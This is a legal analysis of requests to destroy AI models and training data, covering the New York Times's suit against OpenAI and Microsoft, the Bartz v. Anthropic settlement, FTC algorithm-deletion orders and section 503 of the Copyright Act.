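# Demands to destroy AI models and datasets in Susman Godfrey's copyright suits

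## The power to order destruction before the AI lawsuits

The American law firm Susman Godfrey has represented copyright owners in two of the best-known lawsuits over artificial intelligence. In one, which began in December 2023, it represents The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Times has asked the court to order the destruction of every language model and training set that incorporates its articles. In the other, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the firm was co-lead counsel for authors who sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Andrews, in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, put the settlement of that case at $1.5 billion. Under its terms, Anthropic must delete the books it took from two pirate libraries but keeps its models.

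Both demands rest on a power over infringing goods that American courts have held for more than a century. People tend to mention it alongside a much newer power, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has used since 2019 to make several companies delete algorithms and the data behind them.

### Training sets and weights

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. To build one, a company first gathers copied texts into a training set. As software works through the texts, the model predicts each next word or fragment of a word. The software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the correct answer slightly more probable next time. After an enormous number of adjustments,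 the company has a file of weights and can run the model without the texts.

The training set is stored separately from the model's weights, so deleting it leaves the weights unchanged, and the company can keep selling the model. If the company deletes only the weights, it can train a replacement on the same data, though it has to pay for the computing again. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* concluded that fully removing illicit data requires deleting the algorithms too. A model can also memorize a particular text, meaning that its weights encode the text strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Copyright owners can then argue that the weights are themselves a copy.

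### Section 503 of the Copyright Act

Section 503 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* separates what a judge may do during a lawsuit from what a judge may do at its end.

Section 503(a) allows a court, "at any time while an action under this title is pending", to impound copies that the copyright owner claims the defendant made or used unlawfully. The court may also impound the equipment for reproducing them and, since Congress amended the section in 2008, records of their manufacture, sale or receipt. Impounding removes these items from the defendant's control but does not destroy them. The House committee that reported on the bill in 1976 wanted seizure to be available as soon as somebody filed suit, without waiting for an injunction.

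Section 503(b) lets a court order destruction only "as part of a final judgment or decree". The copies must be "found" to infringe, not just "claimed" to. So unless the defendant agrees, the plaintiff has to win first, which in an AI case means defeating the fair use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's permission.

Under section 503(b), a court can order the destruction of two classes of object. The first is infringing copies, those "made or used in violation of the copyright owner's exclusive rights". The committee chose "made or used" so that judges could deal with copies that were lawfully made and acquired but then put to an infringing use, such as an unauthorized rental. The second class is the "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives, or other articles" by which such copies may be reproduced. An article such as a printing plate can fall in this class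 without being an infringing copy itself. Congress had no reason in 1976 to consider whether a file of model weights belongs in either class.

Even for objects that plainly fall within the section, the judge "may" order destruction but does not have to, and may choose some "other reasonable disposition" instead. Under the older statute, a court could have infringing articles delivered up for destruction. The committee wanted something more flexible. Its report said a judge could have the articles sold, give them to the plaintiff, or choose any other outcome that was just and would "avoid needless waste". That phrase is not in the statute, but a defendant with an expensive model to protect is likely to quote it.

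### The eBay test, and whether it governs destruction

A copyright owner can also seek an injunction under section 502, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The leading decision on permanent injunctions is *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. Under that decision, a plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that legal remedies such as money damages cannot make up for the injury, that the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

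The Supreme Court arrived at this by rejecting two rules from the lower courts. The trial judge had reasoned that a patent owner willing to license its patents could not show irreparable harm, and the appeals court that an injunction should follow infringement in all but exceptional cases. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, added that it had also consistently refused to make injunctions automatic in copyright cases.

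One of the precedents Thomas cited was *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), in which the newspaper was the defendant. The Court ruled that the Times had infringed freelance writers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases, but said a judge did not necessarily have to order the articles removed.

In a concurring opinion in *eBay*, Chief Justice Roberts noted that since at least the early nineteenth century courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of patent cases where they found infringement, because money protects a right to exclude poorly. Justice Kennedy replied in another concurrence that damages may well be enough where the invention is "but a small component" of the product and the owner wants the injunction mainly as leverage in bargaining. A newspaper's archive is a small component of a large language model's training set, so AI defendants have an obvious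 use for Kennedy's argument. They can also point to section 504 of the Copyright Act, which allows a court to award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

*eBay* does not settle whether this test also controls destruction, because the opinion discusses section 502 and never mentions section 503. One could argue that 503(b) is a separate grant of power with its own standard, which allows any reasonable disposition. But an order telling a defendant to destroy its property is in effect an injunction, and 503(b) also contains the word "may", on which Thomas relied in section 502. The argument for applying the test seems stronger. Even if 503(b) has its own standard, a judge deciding what is "reasonable" would probably weigh hardship and the public interest.

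An order to destroy infringing works can be overturned on appeal, as happened in *Cariou v. Prince*. In 2011 a federal judge in New York found that the artist Richard Prince had infringed Patrick Cariou's copyright by using his photographs in paintings. The judge ordered Prince and his gallery to hand over the infringing works, including unsold paintings, for Cariou to have impounded, destroyed or otherwise disposed of as he chose. Two years later the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found that 25 of the 30 works were fair use and vacated the order. If Cariou had already destroyed the paintings, the reversal would have done Prince little good. The Second Circuit also hears appeals from the district where the Times filed its suit.

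### The FTC's deletion orders

Algorithmic disgorgement is a remedy that requires a company to delete models or algorithms built from data it obtained or used unlawfully. The name comes from ordinary disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up its profits. Most FTC orders of this kind rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

The first target was Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling company. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, an app told Facebook users that it would not download their names or other identifiable information, then collected their Facebook IDs. It also reached the profiles of 50 to 65 million friends of roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users. Aleksandr Kogan, the app's developer, used survey answers and Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that scored people's personalities. The FTC's *Final Order* of November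 2019 gave the company ten days to delete the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that originated even partly from it.

The legal basis was deception under Section 5. Cambridge Analytica did not consent to the order, but it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the Commission took the allegations as true. Phillips described the deletion clause in one sentence and gave no separate reason for extending it to algorithms. Kogan and the chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled on similar terms.

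Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, was the first operating business to lose its models this way. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2021) gave the company thirty days to delete photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had ninety days to delete any models or algorithms developed from users' biometric information, along with "face embeddings" (strings of numbers computed from faces) for which users had not given express consent. The order exempted anything the company had to keep as evidence in pending litigation, a duty that is also important in the AI copyright cases. Everalbum consented to the order, which was issued under the FTC Act, without admitting wrongdoing, and gave up its right to judicial review. Mintz (2024) reported that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models.

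This was a change of policy. Weil (2021) pointed out that the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data allegedly collected in breach of children's privacy law. In a statement on Everalbum quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, one commissioner called the new approach "an important course correction".

The next order was based on children's privacy law. The FTC alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) rule by collecting data from children as young as eight through a weight-loss app without parental permission. The companies had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. A federal court approved the order in March 2022, but both companies' lawyers had signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated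 Order* (2022) requesting it.

The home-camera company Ring got softer terms in June 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required it to delete customers' recordings from before March 2018 that staff or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research, face embeddings from the same period, and models developed from that review. But Ring could keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible", provided its chief executive swore to that and explained why. Ring, charged with deception and unfairness under Section 5, agreed to the order and waived appeal but admitted none of the allegations.

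In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had led employees to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. Rite Aid agreed to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them, to direct third parties to do the same, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC mainly alleged unfair practices, but also that the company had breached a 2010 data-security order. The earlier cases were mostly about how companies had gathered or handled data, whereas the main harm here came from using the system on shoppers.

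### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) recounts that the order called for an AI Action Plan. The plan instructed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Hogan Lovells. In December 2025 the agency accordingly set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Mondaq described that order as a ban on generating customer reviews. Because the order restricted a service, setting it aside is little direct evidence of the FTC's position on deleting models.

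On March 30, 2026, the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid over its sharing of users' photos without demanding any deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that data and algorithm deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that the agency had not ruled out any option. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, noted that a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney had not required deletion either.

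OkCupid had given nearly three million photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reported that the company certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them.

### Criticism of the remedy

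*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) offers the most developed critique of the remedy and counts at least nine FTC settlements that used it after Cambridge Analytica. Lee distinguishes deletion that responds to unlawful data collection from deletion that responds to harmful use, and thinks both often harm the wrong party. Usually one company collects the data for an AI product, another trains the model, and others build services on it. Deleting the model may ruin a customer who did nothing wrong and barely affect the company that broke the law.

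Practising lawyers have raised a simpler objection, that deletion can be disproportionate. Wilson Sonsini observed that WW and Kurbo would have to delete a whole model even if they had lawfully collected most of the data in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warned that deletion could become a standard penalty in cases where the algorithms were not the real issue. LexBlog made the opposite complaint about large companies, arguing that they can absorb the loss and rebuild within days or weeks, while small ones cannot. That was plausible for the face-recognition models of 2021, but it applies poorly to frontier language models, which cost vastly more to train.

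Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, gave the main reply. She reasoned that the agency routinely makes companies surrender ill-gotten money, and that a model built on ill-gotten data is the same kind of gain. A company that deletes the data but keeps the model loses only raw material it has already used. Deletion also filled a gap in the FTC's powers. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and Everalbum paid nothing.

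This answers the charge that deletion is gratuitous. It responds less well to concerns about the innocent customer in Lee's supply chain or about destroying a model that is 99% lawful. Ring's exception for infeasible deletion partly addresses practicality, but it depends on whether the company can delete a model, not on whether deletion would be proportionate.

### Why these orders carry little weight in a copyright case

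None of the five companies made the FTC defend the remedy before a judge. Four signed agreements, and the fifth was bankrupt and did not respond. Everalbum waived the requirement that the Commission state findings of fact and conclusions of law, so its order contains no reasoning for another court to follow. Judges did enter some of the orders, but they review settlements under a more lenient standard, which the government invoked in the Disney case in the FTC's *Stipulation for Entry of Order*. Under that standard, a judge decides roughly whether the settlement is fair, reasonable and lawful, not whether the agency could have won the same terms from an unwilling defendant.

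The FTC's power also has a different source. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, Phillips relied on the Commission's authority to frame orders broadly enough to prevent similar violations in future. Under section 503(b), a copyright judge must find that the item to be destroyed is an infringing copy or an article for reproducing one. The FTC's usual formula, "developed in whole or in part using" somebody's data, requires a much looser connection, and a model could satisfy it without containing a recoverable trace of any particular photo. The FTC's targets also had no defense comparable to fair use.

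The orders are more useful to the Times as evidence that a company can find the models derived from a given body of data, delete them within ninety days and swear that it has done so. Paravision did this with face-recognition software, though on a far smaller scale than GPT.

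## The New York Times's request, from December 2023 to the pending fair use ruling

The Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI on December 27, 2023, after months of licensing talks with them failed. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) asks for money, a permanent injunction, legal costs and the destruction, under section 503(b), of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate ...". GPT is OpenAI's family of language models. The demand also applies to Microsoft, which the Times alleged has its own copies of OpenAI's latest models.

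### What the request would cover

Read literally, the request covers whole training sets, including text unrelated to the Times. It also covers models that did not exist when the Times sued, provided they "incorporate" its articles. "Incorporate" could mean that OpenAI trained the model on Times articles, in which case it would probably have to destroy most GPT models. Or it could mean that the model still contains the articles, which the Times would have to prove for each model.

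The lawsuit covers far fewer models. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal district court in Manhattan, is hearing the Times's case together with several others against OpenAI. In December 2025, he put on hold claims in a related suit by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, about any model that was not already in the combined litigation (Stein, *Opinion & Order*, 2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI’s alleged circumvention* (2025) listed nine such models, including o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By elimination, the active claims concern earlier models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on which ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

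A win for the Times would not by itself justify an order to destroy GPT-5 or its successors, because destruction requires a finding of infringement. The Times would need another finding for those models, though the first win would be a very useful precedent. In the meantime, OpenAI could lose models that it has already replaced.

### The claims and evidence behind the request

The complaint contains a separate theory of infringement for each thing the Times wants destroyed. The New York Times alleged that OpenAI copied millions of articles into its training sets, some from the newspaper's own websites and some from other people's datasets, and that OpenAI and Microsoft then stored, processed and copied those sets on Microsoft's supercomputers. These claims are comparatively easy to prove because a training set contains the articles as text.

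The Times alleged that the companies also infringe by storing and copying GPT models that "themselves have memorized" its articles, which would make the models' weights infringing copies. It made this allegation "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

The main evidence in 2023 was Exhibit J, a collection of ChatGPT outputs that closely matched Times articles. It ran to more than 100 pages, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts to force the model to reproduce its training text, a claim the company repeats in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI was still trying to obtain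 those prompts and question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

By September 2026 both sides had run far larger tests. The results below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), so they are OpenAI's account of both its own tests and its opponents'.

| Test | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched real ChatGPT conversations | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
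| OpenAI's expert asked about randomly chosen articles | 710 works, over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's expert used prompts designed to force copying | 19 works, over 9,400 prompts | On average 2.3% of the text |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried to force copying | Over 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6% of the works; on average under 4.4% of each of those |

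The first two rows are good evidence that ordinary users almost never see a copied article. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that a judge had also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs that predate its filter against regurgitation. These logs do not seem to have changed that conclusion much, since the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

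The last row matters more for a destruction order, though, because the Times has to show what the weights contain, however rarely a user's prompt produces it. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles. If a rate close to the 2.6% that OpenAI presents as tiny held for those articles, the models would contain recoverable pieces of more than 100,000 of them.

### From the 2025 ruling to the current complaint

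OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the case. Allyn (2025) reported in *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* that he refused in March 2025. He gave his reasons on April 4. The central copyright claims survived. Stein dismissed an unfair competition claim and the Times's claims that the companies had stripped copyright notices from its articles, but he let the newspaper plead the copyright-notice claims again. It later did so against OpenAI alone.

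In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court revised the test for contributory infringement, which is liability for helping somebody else infringe. OpenAI asked for judgment on the affected claims, and on June 25, 2026, The New York Times' *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026) requested permission to amend the newspaper's complaint. The attached draft (The New York Times, 2026) dropped a claim that the companies had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users and a claim that ChatGPT had damaged the newspaper's trademarks. It added allegations that Microsoft had deliberately induced OpenAI to infringe. The wording of the destruction request did not change.

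*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that in August Stein rejected the draft's new theories against Microsoft, dismissed the two abandoned claims for good and gave the Times fifteen days to file a complaint that matched his order. The resulting complaint, dated August 21, is now before the court. Stein's order dealt with theories of liability, so the complaint very probably still includes the destruction request. Losing those claims should not weaken the request, because it depends on the allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft did the copying themselves.

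### Demanding destruction while needing the evidence

The Times wants OpenAI to eventually delete its models and training sets, but it has spent much of the lawsuit trying to stop the company from deleting data. These positions are consistent because the data is evidence until judgment, and OpenAI has a duty to preserve it. After judgment, a court could order the company to destroy a training set that it would have punished the company for destroying earlier.

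The longest dispute has been over ChatGPT's logs, which the news organizations wanted to search for copied articles. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, noted in *Order* (2025) that OpenAI's deletion of some logs had first come up in January 2025. That May, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI objected that this covered chats its users had chosen to erase. The ongoing duty ended in October, with some exceptions, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

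The two sides then fought over how many logs OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later objected to producing even the 20 million, citing privacy, but Stein upheld Wang's order to produce them. The 24 verbatim passages on which OpenAI now relies come from that sample.

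The book authors' case includes a dispute over two training sets, Books1 and Books2. OpenAI took them from pirate libraries and later deleted them, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site. The site reported that OpenAI first explained the deletion by saying it had stopped using the sets, then argued that all its reasons were privileged. Wang rejected the privilege argument in November 2025, as Law360 also reported. The ruling gave the authors access to internal messages about the deletion but did not decide whether the deletion was improper.

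Each side has also accused the other of destroying evidence. In 2024 the Times complained that OpenAI had erased data on machines set up for the newspaper's experts. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive. It also accused the Times of deleting records of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

On July 9, 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reported. They alleged that the company had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The News Plaintiffs (2026) devoted a separate part of their motion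 to the claim that OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search the training sets. OpenAI responded in August that the plaintiffs were mischaracterizing events and complaining about routine practice, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). The court had not ruled on the motion when the parties filed their main arguments in September.

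Those search tools could also affect the remedy. If OpenAI can find Times articles in a training set, it can probably remove them, and a judge might prefer that to destroying the whole set. The tools may therefore help the Times prove copying but make it harder to justify deleting the whole set.

Even if the Times won, a judge would probably delay destruction until the other plaintiffs' cases and any appeals were over, or exempt material needed as evidence, as the FTC did in its Everalbum order. The authors and the other publishers rely on much of the same data, and Ziff Davis still has claims about newer models on hold.

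### The fair use motions

On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organizations all asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are undisputed. Ian Crosby of Susman Godfrey signed the news organizations' 92-page brief. According to PPC Land, the news organizations want Stein to reject the fair use defense and find both companies liable for acquiring the articles and training models on them. They also want Microsoft held liable for "grounding", which means fetching articles to help a chatbot answer a question, and for the chatbot's answers. They are holding back the same claims against OpenAI until the court rules on the sanctions motion.

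One of their examples is a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles that OpenAI got from a research consortium whose license allowed only non-commercial use.

The rulings the plaintiffs are seeking include one that copyright law's minimum award of $750 applies to each article rather than each newspaper issue, but none on destruction. If all 6,030,928 of the Times's articles qualified, the minimum would total about $4.5 billion. A sum that large would help OpenAI argue, under the *eBay* test, that money is a sufficient remedy.

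OpenAI argued that its models learn facts and patterns of language, which nobody owns, and that this learning serves a completely different purpose from informing readers. It added that over 95% of the Times articles at issue appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981, so ChatGPT hardly competes with them. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported that Microsoft made a similar argument about its Copilot chatbot.

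Both sides had to address *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two 2025 California decisions that found AI training to be fair use. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times distinguished them by arguing that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that the models' output competed with their books. It also pointed out that Stein has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, not trial judges in California. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that the news organizations filed their opposition in October, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

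The US Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated September 1, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use and that a contrary ruling would harm competition and national security. In a footnote that bears directly on destruction, it argued that any remedy must go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief, and that a "tiny sliver" of copied outputs could not justify a remedy that cut off the models' other uses, let alone training. This is a good argument if Stein finds infringement only in the outputs, but a much weaker one if he finds that the training itself was unlawful, because the infringement would then involve every article in the set.

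In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If Stein agreed, the Times could win damages and an injunction against the browsing feature and still have little basis for destroying a model, because the infringing text would have come from the web rather than the model's weights.

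Rijo wrote that the ruling was still pending on November 2, and OpenAI's list of court filings showed no ruling in late November. Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. If he rejects the fair use defense, the Times must still prove infringement for particular works and models, at trial if necessary. He would have to consider destruction only after that.

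### Relief in the firm's other AI cases

It is hard to say whether the request is typical of Susman Godfrey. The firm also represents authors in the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Authors Guild, the authors' September motion asks the court to find that the companies infringed by pirating books, training on them and trading them with each other, and to reject fair use. The motion doesn't ask for destruction, but neither does the Times's motion. Because the authors' motion is about liability, the omission is weak evidence of what they will eventually want.

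Susman Godfrey also may not have chosen the wording alone, since a second law firm, Rothwell Figg, signed the Times's complaint too, and clients have a say in what they ask for. *Bartz* is the better comparison because the firm's clients in that case agreed to settlement terms for deletion, and those terms did not cover the models.

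## What the Bartz settlement destroys and what it leaves

In June 2025, before Susman Godfrey's clients settled with Anthropic, the judge in *Bartz* ruled that training language models on their books was fair use. The Times is still arguing against fair use. The ruling left the clients a strong claim over the pirated files Anthropic had collected, and the settlement's deletion terms follow the same division between training and pirated files.

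### The pirated library files

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the collection. In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). These totals include duplicates. The two libraries supplied five copies of *The Herd*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Andrea Bartz.

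Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to evidence that Alsup quoted, but it kept the files. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, many of them used. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic added the scans to the pirated files in a "research library" that it planned to keep forever.

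### Training was fair use and the pirated library was not

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training, and that this purpose excused every step. Alsup judged each use separately. He found training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books, and ruled that it was fair use. He also approved the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each print book and replaced it with one digital copy.

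Alsup did not accept Anthropic's downloading of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and each pirated copy took the place of one it could have bought. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the resulting damages. He also doubted that any company could justify pirating books that were for sale, even if it trained on them immediately and then discarded them. He did not need to decide that point, but if other judges agree, a company will not escape liability by deleting pirated files promptly.

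The ruling's treatment of the models matters most for a destruction order. The authors argued that each trained model retained "compressed" copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true and still ruled for Anthropic, reasoning that any copies inside a model served the same transformative purpose as the training. After that, the authors would have struggled to get a model destroyed under section 503(b), which requires a finding of infringement.

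The Times can argue that this ruling shouldn't control its case. The *Bartz* plaintiffs never alleged that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup wrote that they would have "a different case" if it had. The parties also settled before an appeals court could review his reasoning.

Alsup then allowed the authors to represent other copyright owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi. He left out Books3 because, according to the law firm Benesch, its incomplete files and sparse catalog data would make titles and authors too hard to identify. He also refused to certify a class for the scanned books. So when the two sides negotiated that August, the class claims still heading to trial covered only the LibGen and PiLiMi files.

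### What section 2.2 requires

The parties signed a term sheet on August 25, 2025, and filed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on September 5. Its deletion terms are in section 2.2, under the heading "Dataset Destruction Obligations".

| Material | Treatment under section 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Original files from LibGen and PiLiMi | Anthropic must destroy them |
| Any copies that originate from those files | Anthropic must destroy them |
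| Scans of print books, and copies of the scans | Anthropic keeps them |
| Files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve | Anthropic may keep them while the duty lasts |
| Books3 | Not mentioned |
| Language models | Not mentioned |

The clause in the second row is broad. Alsup described how Anthropic made a working copy of each book it selected for training, then a cleaned copy, then a version converted into numbers. If the book came from LibGen or PiLiMi, all of these originate from the downloaded files. Read literally, the clause also covers every file from the two libraries, including books whose owners receive no money from the settlement.

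Anthropic has to finish the destruction within 30 days of final judgment and certify it in writing to co-lead class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. Section 2.2 does not require Anthropic to inform the court or the public, or to let an outside expert check.

The exception for scans greatly reduces what Anthropic loses. Anthropic had bought and scanned every book at issue in the three authors' own claims, so it can destroy the pirated copies and still have those books in digital form.

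Alsup called the clause "an injunction" in the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). But the company consented to it, as in most of the FTC cases, so no judge had to decide whether a court could have imposed it.

### Why the models survive

In section 3.1 of the agreement, Anthropic represented that no portion of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. If this is true, deleting the Claude models that Anthropic sells would not undo any use of those two datasets. The statement does not cover Books3 or models that Anthropic never released.

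The second gap matters because Anthropic did train models on the pirated books. Alsup cited evidence that it had used at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. Anthropic explained this use in August 2026, when it answered a suit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who had opted out of the settlement. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes the filing in *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026). Anthropic said it had used the books in research training runs from 2021 to late 2022. By its account, it stopped a run in October 2022, removed the LibGen and PiLiMi data and started again, at a cost of about $5 million, and the new run produced Claude 1.

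That account would reconcile Anthropic's representation with Alsup's evidence, but no court has tested it. Alsup complained in 2025 that Anthropic had resisted disclosing which books it trained on. The company had given the authors a spreadsheet showing the makeup of its training data, then taken it back.

If the research models still exist, an author could argue that Anthropic must destroy them as "copies that originate from the torrented copies." A court would have to accept that a model's weights contain copies of books. Even then, the argument would probably fail, because the section's heading refers to datasets and the authors gave up their claims over the past development of models.

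Under the release, defined in section 1.29 of the settlement, class members gave up claims "for any relief of any kind", including injunctions, over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning, keeping and use of the listed works. The definition specifically includes training. So a novelist who stayed in the class cannot now ask a court to order the deletion of an older Claude model on the ground that Anthropic trained it on her listed book.

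She can still sue over any Claude output that reproduces her book, whatever its date, and over anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) stressed that the settlement gives the company no permission for future training. If Anthropic trains a new model on a scan of her book, she could sue again, but she would probably lose under Alsup's reasoning. Authors who opted out released no claims, and neither did owners of books missing from the settlement's list.

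### The final approval and the objection asking for deletion

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement and entered final judgment on July 20, 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approves $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. When she set the lawyers' fees, she listed the destruction of the pirated files as a benefit to the class.

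Class members and others had filed 54 objections or comments. One objector, Hale, asked for the deletion of Anthropic's AI models. Others wanted licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín overruled these requests together because they "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". She added that the settlement already provided for destroying the class's pirated works, and she cited Anthropic's representation about its commercial models. She also noted that the authors kept their claims over outputs and future harm.

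The word "thereunder" limits the judge's statement to remedies available under the settlement. Judges reviewing a settlement can approve or reject it but cannot add terms. She made no finding that a model infringed anyone's copyright and did not discuss section 503(b). She therefore did not decide whether a court could order a model destroyed if a plaintiff proved infringement at trial.

OpenAI may still point out that the Times's own law firm recommended a settlement in *Bartz* that left every model intact, and that a judge found the deal adequate. The Times has a good answer. The *Bartz* plaintiffs had already lost on training, and the company denied using the disputed files in its products, so their settlement is weak evidence of what a newspaper should get if it wins on training.

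### Whether Anthropic has destroyed the files

Thirty days from the final judgment ended on August 19, 2026. If the period instead began when the settlement took full effect, after the time for appeals had run out, it would still have ended by early October. Class Counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 2, notes that both sides agreed the settlement had already taken full effect.

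There appears to be no public confirmation that Anthropic has destroyed anything. In their September report, class counsel accounted for the settlement fund to the cent but did not mention the files. In late November, the home page of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website covered payments and disputes between claimants, but not destruction. These omissions are weak evidence that Anthropic failed to comply, since it sends its certification privately to class counsel. If class counsel never received it, they could ask Martínez-Olguín to enforce the agreement, because she kept jurisdiction over it.

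There is better evidence that some of the text survived, at least until the deadline. Anthropic filed its answer to Gilbert on August 19, the thirtieth day. PayAuthors reported that the company said in the answer that it still used LibGen text as reference data in a filter that blocks Claude's outputs when they match existing text.

That reference text seems to fall within section 2.2 because it is a copy that originates from the downloaded files. The exception for preservation duties might let Anthropic store the text as evidence, but it seems unlikely to let the company keep using the text in a product. The release also doesn't cover use after August 25, 2025. Alsup expressly left copies used for filtering out of his fair use ruling, so Anthropic cannot rely on that ruling to defend those copies.

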